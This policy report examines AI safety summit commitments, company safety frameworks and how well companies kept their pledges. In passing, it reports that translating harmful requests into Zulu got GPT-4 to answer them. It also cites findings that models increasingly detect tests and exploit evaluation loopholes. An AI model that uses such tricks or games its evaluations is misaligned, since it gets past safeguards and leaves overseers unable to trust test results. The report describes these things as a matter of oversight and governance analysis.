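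Use of a warning-sharing service can fall even when it has good formats and a good law behind it. The US Department of Homeland Security runs an automated service with both, but its inspector general reported in 2024 that the number of warnings shared through it fell by 93 percent between 2020 and 2022. Governments can also be reluctant to share what they know. The German Marshall Fund called secrecy about state behaviour the biggest obstacle to making cyber norms work, and argued that company data is of limited use unless governments add their own intelligence.

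Companies share much less when the news reflects badly on them. A hacked firm may face angry customers, lawsuits and a fall in its share price, and many have stayed silent for as long as they could. Governments in the United States and Europe now require companies to report certain breaches, because voluntary sharing had never covered them well.

### Do the same conditions hold for AI?

They hold best when outsiders misuse a model. If a criminal group uses a chatbot to write malware, the developer, its competitors and the police all want to stop it. The developer can share the group's account details, internet addresses and methods, much of it in existing formats and, in the United States, under existing legal protection. According to Bernard, OpenAI has a team that investigates such abuse and regularly publishes reports on influence operations it has disrupted.

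Disclosure is different when the danger lies in the model. A developer that tells a government its unreleased system can help make a biological weapon is providing evidence against its own product. The government may ask for a delay, a regulator may open a case, and a lawyer may later ask why the company went ahead. Both the government and the company want to avoid a catastrophe, but the company also wants to release the model, which the government may oppose.

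Such warnings also have no common format. A report of a software flaw can name the product and the affected versions, and anyone with a copy can check it. But a finding that a model gives dangerous help with biology depends on who used it, with what instructions, and how the testers measured success, so two laboratories can disagree about the same model without either making a mistake. Legal protection is also incomplete, since the 2015 act covers signs of cyberattacks and was not written for biology test results.

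Repeated contact is the condition closest to being met. The British and American testing institutes deal with the same few developers each time a major model comes out. If the developers keep taking part, those meetings could build the kind of trust that keeps threat analysts talking to each other.

Anthropic did warn about its own product in April 2026, when it announced what Mythos could do. It also started Project Glasswing, through which more than 40 large companies, including Microsoft and Cisco, used the model to find and repair flaws before attackers had a similar model. The warning was valuable but easier to give than most, because the flaws were in other companies' software and customers would pay for the ability that made Mythos dangerous. Developers do publish less flattering findings, such as the accounts of misbehaving agents in July 2026, but they choose which ones to publish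 and when.

Vulnerability disclosure gives more reason for hope, because software companies learned over decades to announce flaws in their own products. Outside researchers helped bring this about, since they could buy the software, find a flaw and threaten to publish it. Since 2014, a team at Google has normally given vendors 90 days before publishing the flaws it finds. A public catalogue, begun in 1999, also helped by giving each flaw its own number. Most important, a company can usually announce a flaw together with its fix.

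Outside researchers cannot examine an AI model before release unless the developer gives them access, and after release most can test only what the company's interface allows. AI models are also harder to fix than ordinary software. A developer can retrain a model or add filters, but often cannot show that a dangerous ability is gone. If the developer has released the model for anyone to download, it cannot recall the copies.

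## What did AI companies promise at the international summits?

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, AI companies promised to set limits on how dangerous their models could be, and to hold back any model they could not keep within those limits. No later summit has produced a stronger safety promise. At the most recent summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, companies promised to provide usage statistics and improve testing in languages other than English.

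### The White House list

The Seoul promises grew out of voluntary commitments that companies made in the United States. In July 2023 the Biden administration announced commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, as EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) reported. Eight more companies joined in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

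The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains eight commitments by AI companies. The main one is red-teaming, in which people inside and outside the company attack a model to find its dangers before a major release. Testers were to check whether the model could help with biological and chemical weapons, was skilled at hacking, or could copy itself. The companies also promised to guard unreleased model weights (the files that make up a trained model), reward outsiders who found flaws, and publish a report on each major new model. They would "work toward" sharing information about dangerous capabilities with each other and with governments.

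Promises that mentioned particular models covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, such as GPT-4 or Claude 2, so they did not cover a new model that was only as good as GPT-4. The companies also promised to look for dangers but did not say what they would do if they found one.

The administration called the list a first step towards binding obligations, and the companies intended their promises to last until regulation covered much the same ground. It is debatable whether regulation now does. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) notes that the United States had no comprehensive federal AI law by mid-2026. However, California and the EU now regulate some of the same matters.

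### Bletchley Park

Britain convened the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). The governments acknowledged that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberately or by accident, and named cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of particular concern.

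In the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, governments asked little of AI companies. They stated that developers of unusually powerful systems had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, and encouraged them to be open about how they plan to measure and limit harmful capabilities. No company signed the declaration, though several developers separately reached an understanding with governments about testing models before release. For companies, the declaration mainly established which dangers governments would ask about next.

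### What the Seoul text requires

Britain and South Korea hosted the next summit on 21 and 22 May 2024 and announced that 16 organisations had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. According to the text, which the policy database AGORA reproduces as AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company promises to:

1. assess the risks of its frontier models before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training;
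2. set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, explain how it chose them, and give specific examples;
3. describe the safeguards that will keep the risk below those thresholds, such as changing how the model behaves or protecting its weights;
4. lay down in advance what it will do if a model reaches a threshold, and "in the extreme" not develop or deploy the model at all.

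The companies were to publish all this in a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, in France. The deadline made this a specific pledge in the sense used earlier, because anyone could check whether a company had published its framework by the day the summit opened.

Suppose a company sets its threshold at a model that could guide a biology graduate through making a dangerous virus, and tests show that its newest model can. The company doesn't have to stop yet, because the threshold applies to the risk that remains after safeguards. It can add filters that block such requests, test again and release the model if it decides that the remaining risk is acceptable. It must hold the model back only if no safeguard is good enough.

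In this example the company chooses the threshold, designs the tests and judges the filters. A competitor could set its threshold much higher, at the point where a model can design a new pathogen unaided, and release a more dangerous product without breaking the same promise. The text requires companies to set testable thresholds but does not specify any.

It also gives companies considerable discretion in other places. The phrase "as appropriate" occurs four times, including in the passage on consulting home governments about thresholds. Companies may withhold information from the public if publishing it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit. They must explain "how, if at all," outsiders help assess their models, so a company could comply by saying that outsiders play no part.

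A company may also change its approach if it publishes its reasons, so it could raise its own thresholds. There was a case for this flexibility in 2024, when the science of testing models was young and any threshold governments set might soon have looked arbitrary. But it makes the promise only as strict as the company's current framework.

The arrangement for sharing information favours companies' home governments. When details are too sensitive to publish, companies should share them with "trusted actors", and the only ones the text names are their home governments or a body that those governments appoint. Nine of the 16 original signatories are American and none is British. Britain, which had done more than any other country to start the summits, could therefore expect confidential details only from companies that chose to treat it as a trusted actor. The text sets no deadline for sharing,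 so a company could warn a government after releasing a model without breaching its commitment.

Companies had begun publishing such frameworks before the summit, in September 2023, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. A few American developers had already adopted the practice, and the hosts' achievement was to get companies in Abu Dhabi, Seoul, Paris and Beijing to promise to do the same by a set date. METR counted twelve published policies by December 2025.

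### Who signed, and who set no limits

The original signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu. Zhipu was the only frontier developer from China, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted. Nvidia, the American startup Magic and two more Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.ai, joined in February 2025, days before the Paris summit, according to MLex (2025). That brought the total to 20.

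DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and ByteDance did not join the Seoul list. In December 2024 they were among 17 Chinese companies that signed a separate set of safety commitments under a state-backed industry alliance. According to Zhang and colleagues, the companies promised to assess models before release, keep testing them afterwards and fix security flaws promptly. In an updated version in July 2025, which five more companies signed, they also promised to assess the abuse of AI "in frontier fields" more thoroughly. None of the promises Zhang and colleagues describe sets a level of danger at which a company must stop, and they recommend that Chinese regulators require companies to set one.

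Governments at Seoul planned to deal with the missing limits themselves. Only ten countries and the EU endorsed the leaders' text, published by the Australian government as *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). But on the second day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU, without China, set a goal of developing shared thresholds for severe risk before the French summit, according to Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*. These thresholds would have given every company the same limit. The ministers' examples of severe risk included a model that helps someone acquire chemical or biological weapons and one that evades human oversight.

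Britain was in less of a hurry to make the promises compulsory. When journalists asked its technology department whether voluntary commitments were enough, the department replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves", according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

### Paris

France hosted the AI Action Summit on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-organiser. Fifty-eight countries, the EU and the African Union Commission endorsed the final statement (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). It neither sets shared thresholds nor mentions the plan to develop them. The signatories "note the voluntary commitments launched" at Bletchley and Seoul, and ask nothing further of developers about severe risks. Most of the statement is about access to AI, jobs, energy use and the danger of market concentration. Leading companies joined a coalition for sustainable AI (The Brussels Times,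 *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI*, 2025).

The United States and Britain refused to sign the summit's statement, for nearly opposite reasons. Britain thought it was unclear about global governance and did not go far enough on national security. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that governments should focus more on AI's opportunities and that heavy European regulation could hold back innovation. Both accounts come from Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, an essay collection from the think tank Carnegie India. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the summit a missed opportunity.

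### New Delhi

India held the AI Impact Summit in February 2026, the first in the series held in a developing country. It drew about 600,000 visitors and 22 heads of state or government, and investors announced more than $200 billion for AI in India.

This time the United States and Britain signed, as did China and Russia. The first published list of endorsers, in the Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), included 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund. Singh and colleagues later counted 92 countries. The declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never uses "safety". The closest it comes to discussing safety is a section on "secure and trusted AI", in which the governments recognise a shared online collection of testing tools and benchmarks.

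Thirteen developers announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* names eleven of them. Four are Indian: Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket. The other seven, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, had all signed at Seoul.

*India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) describes two promises by the developers. They promised to publish anonymised, aggregated data on how people use their systems, so that policymakers can study the effects on jobs, skills and productivity, and to strengthen their testing of models in underrepresented languages and cultural settings. Nolan calls these "safety commitments", which overstates them, because neither deals with weapons, hacking or loss of control, and neither specifies when a company should hold a model back.

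The usage promise probably changed little at Anthropic, which already published such data in its Economic Index and offered the same data to Australia six weeks later. The promise on languages is more plausibly new. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, call it the first of its kind and credit years of work by researchers and civil society groups. They also explain that testing in more languages is harder than translating an English test, because a translated set of health questions may contain nothing about tuberculosis, which is common in India and now much rarer in the West. They want companies to publish their results and let independent evaluators check them, but the promise is not binding.

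Testing in more languages could also improve safety in the sense meant at the earlier summits. In 2023, researchers at Brown University found that when they translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu, GPT-4 often answered ones it would have refused in English. A company would find such failures by testing its safeguards in Zulu, but the announced promise also allows it to test only the quality of its model's Zulu, which would miss them.

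The table sets the four summits side by side. The counts of references to AI safety come from Singh and colleagues.

| Summit | Who endorsed the main text | References to AI safety | New company text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | 15 | None (a separate understanding on testing) |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | 14 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments, 16 signatories, later 20 |
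| Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | 6 | None on severe risks |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 92 countries, the EU and a UN fund | 0 | Frontier AI Impact Commitments, 13 signatories |

### A wider conversation or a lost venue?

Word counts are a crude measure because a government can take a danger seriously while calling it a security issue. The subject did change, though, and observers disagree about whether this was an improvement.

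Singh and colleagues think the New Delhi summit established that spreading AI's benefits is a proper basis for international cooperation, even before governments have settled the questions of safety. ISAS (2026), a South Asian studies institute in Singapore, likewise describes the summit as widening an agenda that had concentrated on safety and frontier risks. That earlier agenda had left many countries out. India, China, Brazil and South Africa were missing from the Seoul Declaration, and the promises companies made at Seoul directed confidential information to their home governments, so countries such as Kenya or Indonesia could not expect to receive it. For a country worried about health care and farming, a summit on access to AI is more useful than one on American companies' risk thresholds.

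Critics reply that other forums already dealt with development, and that only the summits were created to address the dangers of advanced AI. According to TIME, the summits were originally meant to help governments coordinate global action against those threats. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, told Nolan that people in the corridors had discussed risks from child safety to loss of control "with greater urgency than ever", but that none of this had reached the official outcome. The computer scientist Stuart Russell was more forgiving. He thought it was a good sign that there were any commitments at all, and hoped they would start a process leading to binding agreements.

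American policy suggests that safety had already become impossible to agree on, rather than that India's agenda pushed it out. At New Delhi, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, rejected centralised oversight of AI. The United States would almost certainly have refused to sign a declaration with shared risk thresholds, as it had refused to sign the much milder Paris text. Singh and colleagues credit India with balancing divergent approaches. It did so partly by asking for less, in a text vague enough for the United States, China and Russia all to sign.

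Still, American opposition is only a partial explanation. Governments could have sought a safety text without the United States, as 21 countries and the European Commission did in September 2026 when they called for mandatory testing. Companies can also make promises without unanimity among states, so the hosts could have asked the seven developers who had signed at Seoul to renew or sharpen their commitments, whatever the declaration said about safety.

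Countries without frontier developers have the most at stake at the summits, because they depend more than the United States does on the promises companies make to everyone. Anthropic announced the hacking abilities of its Mythos model less than two months after the New Delhi summit, and networks in developing countries run much of the same software as networks in rich countries.

### Geneva, June 2027

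Switzerland will host the fifth summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". Its two priorities are the opportunities of AI and its "trustworthy, responsible and safe use", according to *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) from BAKOM, the Swiss communications office. Safety is thus back on the programme, at least as it concerns how people use AI. The Swiss government has appointed Fabiola Gianotti, who led the particle physics laboratory CERN until 2025, as its delegate for the summit.

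In one of the Carnegie India essays, Tejas Bharadwaj suggested in April that Switzerland open talks on a laboratory like CERN that would audit AI models for the whole world. Bharadwaj saw little interest among the leading AI powers in an international watchdog, but thought that developing countries and startups needed access to expensive tests that only large companies and a few governments can run. Swiss organisers have not announced such a plan, and the preparatory meetings are open to proposals from governments, companies, researchers and civil society.

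Britain intends to pursue its own agreement on human control of AI, the proposed Manchester Compact, through the G20 in 2027. The United Arab Emirates, home to two of the original Seoul signatories, will host the summit after Geneva, in 2028, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit*.

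## Have the companies kept their summit promises?

Twelve of the 20 companies that signed the Seoul commitments have published the safety framework they promised. Most of these frameworks are so loosely worded that an outsider could not tell whether the companies were following them. When companies have acted on a framework, they have usually added safeguards and released the model anyway, which the Seoul text allows.

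### Who published, and when

The original 16 signatories had until the Paris summit opened on 10 February 2025 to publish their safety frameworks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before the Seoul summit, as METR noted in August 2024, although Google DeepMind's was only a few days old when the summit began. METR counted twelve published frameworks by March 2025 and found the same twelve when it counted again in December.

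The table follows the signatory list in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

| What the company published | Signatories |
|---|---|
| A framework before the Seoul summit | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI |
| A framework after it | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |
| A document of another kind | IBM, Samsung |
| Nothing | 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

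IBM summarised the governance practices it already had, and Samsung wrote a framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR counts neither, because the promise was about severe risks.

All three Chinese signatories are among the eight without a framework, as Zhang and colleagues point out, but so are companies from the United States, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Some have better excuses than others. Microsoft had hired most of Inflection's staff two months before the summit, so Inflection was hardly a frontier developer by the time it signed. MiniMax and 01.AI joined only three days before the deadline and could not have been expected to write a serious policy by then, but they have had plenty of time since. Mistral and Zhipu signed at the start and still build strong models, so it's hard to think of an excuse for them.

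Some companies met the deadline with only a draft or an incomplete framework. xAI had a draft ready for Paris but did not publish the finished version until 20 August 2025 (Future of Life Institute, 2025). The Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog group, graded the original 16 companies nine days after the deadline and found that ten had not fulfilled every part of the promise. Six got an F, probably the six that had no framework. The other four, including Meta and xAI, had published documents that left out parts of what they had promised. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-.

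METR's count of December 2025 seems to be the latest full one. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which graded nine developers in July, suggests that little had changed by then. Mistral received an F for safety frameworks, and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, received a D-. Mistral may have written a framework that only officials have seen, because it signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and signatories must give their frameworks to the European Commission's AI Office. But that would not fulfil the promise it made at Seoul to publish one.

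### What the twelve frameworks contain

Of the twelve frameworks in METR's December 2025 comparison, nine defined levels of dangerous ability that would trigger stronger protection, nine gave conditions for stopping a release, and eight gave conditions for stopping development. Only six companies had all three of these elements promised at Seoul: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft.

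On a strict reading, six of the 20 signatories had written down what they promised at Seoul. That reading is slightly unfair to a company like Naver, because a company could set a threshold for risk without defining one for a model's abilities. But it is fair to Cohere, because METR found none of the three elements in the company's framework, which deals with malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory results and insecure code.

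Even the six use very different thresholds. OpenAI counts a model as highly capable in biology if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Meta says it will stop development if a model would "uniquely enable" one of its catastrophe scenarios and Meta cannot reduce the danger. If a competitor had already released a model that could coach a novice through making a known virus, a new OpenAI model with the same ability would still cross OpenAI's threshold, because the comparison is with 2021. Meta could argue that its own model enables nothing unique, and its wording gives it more room to do so as the models already on the market become more dangerous.

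The most detailed study of the frameworks comes from SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scores all twelve on each of 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gives reasons and supporting quotations for every score.

The criteria follow the steps a careful company would take. It first identifies the risks, including ones nobody has thought of yet. Then it decides how much risk it will accept, stated as a probability and severity of harm, and turns that into pairs of measurable triggers and responses. In an invented example, if a model scores above 60 percent on a virology test, the filters must block 99 percent of attempts to get dangerous virology help from it. If the filters can't meet that target, the company pauses. It also chooses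 the safeguards and decides who inside the company makes the decisions and who checks them.

Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. The table gives the median for each of the four parts of the study, along with the score of an imaginary company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Best practice of all twelve combined |
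|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks (safeguards) | 21% | 54% |
| Governance inside the company | 20% | 75% |

Across all criteria, the imaginary company would score 54 percent. This is the study's most useful figure because companies can reasonably say that a young industry shouldn't have to match nuclear power yet, but they can't say that about practices their competitors have already adopted. The gap is widest in governance, where companies could improve without new science. Seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors, and only Anthropic described a role like chief risk officer in any detail.

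Every company scored below 25 percent on stating how much risk it would accept. Many of the frameworks use words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without defining how to measure them. Most companies scored close to zero on looking for unknown dangers. On loss of control over a model, the companies mostly described research they would like to do, rather than safeguards.

The wording matters most for decisions that would cost a company money, such as pausing development. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for such steps, and don't make clear who has the final say. Outsiders can't predict what a company will do or determine afterwards whether it kept its promise, so much of what looked like a specific pledge is in effect only a statement of principle.

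Stelling and colleagues scored only what companies wrote, so a company with good habits and a poor document will do badly. The benchmark also comes partly from their own organisation, SaferAI, whose Siméon Campos co-wrote this study and led the earlier paper that laid out the ideal framework. A low score does not show that a company broke its promises, because the benchmark includes internal audits and numerical probabilities of harm, which the Seoul text never asked for.

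Better wording would not solve every problem, because a threshold works only if tests can detect that a model has crossed it. In the scientific report that governments commissioned at Bletchley Park, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A company could therefore follow its framework exactly and still release a model that it would have held back if the tests had worked.

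### The promises made to the White House

Researchers have checked companies' commitments to the Biden administration more thoroughly than those from Seoul. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 signatories, including Apple, which joined a year after the first seven. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken word for word from the text. A company got a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers separately scored each company on each indicator. They agreed on 76 percent of the 480 scores and settled the rest with their co-authors.

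The 16 companies averaged 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, and Apple scored lowest with 13.

Companies did best on marking AI-generated audio and images, averaging 92 percent. Companies that make no such models got the points automatically, which raised the average, but the eight that do make them averaged 84 percent, still higher than the average for any other commitment. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. (The paper also gives 22.9 percent for this, but the individual scores it describes fit the lower figure.) The next weakest was rewarding outsiders who report flaws, at 34 percent.

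Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with governments. Both had signed agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute direct access to their models. All 16 companies belonged to a consortium that the institute ran, but Wang and colleagues found no evidence that companies gave it any non-public information. So more than a year after most of them had promised to work towards telling governments about dangerous capabilities, there was no public evidence that 14 of the 16 had done so.

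The scores count only public evidence, but only one of the eight commitments, on reporting, obliged companies to publish anything. A company with excellent security that it kept secret would therefore score zero for it. The very low score for protecting weights is probably the least reliable guide to conduct, since companies have good reasons not to reveal their security measures to attackers. Wang and colleagues answer that at least one company had published something on every indicator, so the others could have too. They were generous elsewhere, giving Meta the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse.

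The study can't show that the White House changed what companies did. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 percent, and the eight that joined two months later averaged 45 percent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's ordinary business was already closer to the promises. They recommend that future signatories publish a report after six months on what they did for each promise, partly so that others can judge whether the companies would have done it anyway.

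The Trump administration has since obtained separate promises. In September 2026, after a meeting with the president, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a four-point plan that includes independent audits, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Independent auditors could check what Wang and colleagues could not, if the companies give them access and let them publish their findings.

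### Google and the meaning of "release"

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, to the public on 25 March 2025 without publishing any safety information alongside it. About three weeks later it published a short model card, which describes how a developer tested a model and what the model's limits are. It added a fuller report at the end of April.

Google had promised the White House a public report on each major new model, and had promised at Seoul to be open about how it put its framework into practice. It explained that the March version was experimental and that the model card would follow when the model left that phase. Taken literally, the promises may have allowed this, because neither text defines a release or says how soon the report must follow.

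That is a poor reading of the promise, though, because safety information is most useful to people deciding whether and how to use a model, and by April they had been using this one for weeks. If a label on the product can postpone the duty, a company can delay for as long as it likes. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments. The company maintained that it was keeping them, and nobody had the authority to settle the dispute.

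### Anthropic drops its pause

Anthropic has both the best record of following its framework and the most striking case of changing one. When it launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not clearly rule out that the model had reached the company's threshold for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. In what it called a precaution, it turned on the stricter protections its policy prescribed, guarding the model's weights more closely and making its safeguards harder to get around. Anthropic published the rule in advance, ran the tests and accepted the burden of stricter protections when the result was unclear, which is roughly how the Seoul text was supposed to work.

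In February 2026, Anthropic removed from the same policy its commitment to pause developing a model if its safety measures were inadequate. According to Zhang and colleagues, the company cited collective action problems, meaning that one company's pause achieves little if the others carry on. METR's policy director feared that without clear thresholds the danger could grow in small steps, none large enough to make anyone stop.

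Anthropic's argument has some force. If several companies are building models of similar strength, one that stops alone barely reduces the danger and may lose its influence over the rest. But this was equally true in May 2024, when Anthropic signed the Seoul commitments, which make no exception for what competitors do. The commitments allow a company to revise its framework if it explains why, and Anthropic did explain. But Anthropic has not withdrawn its promise not to develop a model at all if the risks can't be kept below the threshold, and the change is much harder to reconcile with that promise.

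OpenAI had already taken a similar position in its April 2025 framework, where it said it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Stelling and colleagues warn that if several companies tie their standards to each other's in this way, they could all lower them together.

Outsiders also have a harder time following the changes. METR's *Published company policies* lists four versions of Anthropic's policy issued between September 2023 and May 2025 and five more in 2026. Frequent revision can mean that a company is learning, but outsiders have to compare each new version with the last to find out what the company no longer promises. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened commitments without a clear justification.

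### Releases that companies delayed

In 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind, like Anthropic, strengthened the safeguards on new models because tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) in *International AI Safety Report*. The companies still released the models, as the Seoul text permits.

Delays are rarer. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed releasing a model whose weights anyone could download, saying it needed more time for safety tests. Its researchers trained the model to be as harmful as they could make it in biology and hacking, and concluded that it still fell short of the company's "High" threshold. OpenAI released it on 5 August, after a delay of only a few weeks. This is probably the clearest public case of a company using a threshold in its framework to decide whether to release a model.

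Z.ai had never published the framework it promised at Seoul, but in August 2026 it announced that it would hold back the weights of its new model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety controls. It warned that the model was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws, as reported in Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

Two weeks of extra testing is better than none, but there was a lot to fix. SaferAI found that the previous version, GLM-5.2, refused none of the offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Z.ai built the new model by training GLM-5.2 further, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains. Anyone with the weights and some skill could probably remove whatever controls Z.ai added in those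 two weeks. Z.ai had also published no threshold, so it could choose both the length of the delay and the result that would end it.

Anthropic gave only selected companies access to its Mythos model, a more serious restriction than either delay. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the framework required this or whether Anthropic judged that releasing such a capable hacking tool would be reckless, and a company with no framework might have made the same choice.

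### What did the Seoul summit cause?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before the summit, so those frameworks were not a result of it. These companies also have the most dangerous models and, on most measures, the better frameworks. The idea of such frameworks came before the summit too, as METR had proposed it in 2023.

The summit is the most likely cause for the other nine, and the best evidence is the timing. Bengio and colleagues found that the number of companies with frameworks more than doubled in 2025, to at least twelve. METR had already counted twelve in March, so at least seven companies must have published in the first three months of the year, around the Paris deadline. METR found no new frameworks in the next nine months. If companies had been adopting them because the idea was spreading or customers wanted them, new ones would probably have kept appearing.

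The laws that now require frameworks came too late to explain this, since the EU finished its code of practice in July 2025 and California passed its law that September. But companies that sell in Europe had seen drafts of the code over the winter and may have acted before it was final, which could partly explain what Microsoft, Amazon and Meta did. This is a weaker explanation for Naver, a South Korean company that published soon after its government had co-hosted the summit.

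Signing at Seoul did not guarantee a good safety framework. In the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 grades for these frameworks, Z.ai and Alibaba both got a D-, and Mistral and DeepSeek both got an F, though only Z.ai and Mistral had signed. This compares only two pairs of companies, and the institute campaigns for stricter rules, but the grades are consistent with the number of signatories that published nothing.

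The deadline did more than signing the pledge to get companies to publish, perhaps because journalists and watchdogs were going to check on that day. The governments seem to have left the checking to them, and METR and the Midas Project worked out which companies had published.

They could do this because the hosts had given them a text to check against. The Midas Project graded companies on the parts of the Seoul promise, and the parliamentarians who wrote to Google could cite it. Critics who could only call a company irresponsible before Seoul could now name the commitment it had broken, and a few companies had to respond.

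Pressure on the companies has faded since the deadline passed. By July 2026 the largest developers had weakened key safety commitments as their models improved, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), which drew on the Future of Life Institute's report. The Seoul text set a date for publishing a framework but none for showing that the company had followed it. The organisers of the Geneva summit could set a deadline of June 2027 for that without a new treaty or law, and the eight companies that have published no framework would be the obvious ones to ask first.

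## What have multistakeholder bodies added?

International bodies on AI have given governments and companies a common vocabulary and a public questionnaire that several leading developers have answered. They have not made any company accept a duty that outsiders could enforce. The only private warning system among them connects six AI developers but no governments.

| Body | Started | Who takes part |
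|---|---|---|
| Partnership on AI | 2016 | Companies, charities, universities and media organisations |
| Global Partnership on AI, now part of the OECD | 2020 | 44 governments and the experts they consult |
| Frontier Model Forum | 2023 | Six AI developers |
| Hiroshima reporting framework | 2025 | Any organisation that builds, supplies or uses advanced AI and chooses to report |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | 2026 | 40 experts on the panel; all UN member states in the dialogue |

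### Definitions that reached the law

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly rich countries, adopted principles for trustworthy AI in 2019. The principles are unenforceable, but the definition of an AI system that came with them has had more effect. The OECD revised the definition in November 2023, and the EU used very similar wording in its AI Act in 2024. As a result, wording that governments negotiated with advice from companies and academics helps determine which products a binding law covers.

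The OECD has also published a common format for reporting AI incidents. Similar formats help cybersecurity warnings spread quickly, so this one could be useful. But the OECD's own incident monitor draws on news reports, so it can alert a ministry only to what journalists have already reported.

The Global Partnership on AI grew out of a more ambitious proposal, made by France and Canada in 2018, for an expert panel modelled on the UN's climate panel. The United States was wary and joined only in 2020, by which time the plan had become a partnership that ran research projects on subjects such as data governance and the future of work. Company staff took part as individual experts, and their employers made no commitments. In 2024 the partnership merged with the OECD's AI work, which gave countries outside the OECD, including India, Brazil and Senegal, a place in the discussions.

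### The Partnership on AI

Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI in 2016. It grew to about a hundred members, none of them governments. Its 2023 guidance on releasing general-purpose models recommends more precautions for more capable models, but it is voluntary. Its framework on AI-generated media is slightly firmer because it asks supporters to publish case studies of how they applied it.

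The digital rights group Access Now left the partnership in 2020, saying it had found no sign that the partnership had changed its member companies' attitudes or made them consult civil society systematically. As a departing member, Access Now may have been too harsh, but it had attended the partnership's meetings.

### The Hiroshima reports

The G7's Hiroshima Process has come closest to getting AI companies to disclose information regularly. In 2023 it produced a code of conduct with eleven actions for developers of advanced AI, including testing models for risks, publishing their limitations and sharing information about incidents. The G7 asked the OECD to monitor how far companies adopted the code, and the OECD opened an online questionnaire for this purpose in February 2025.

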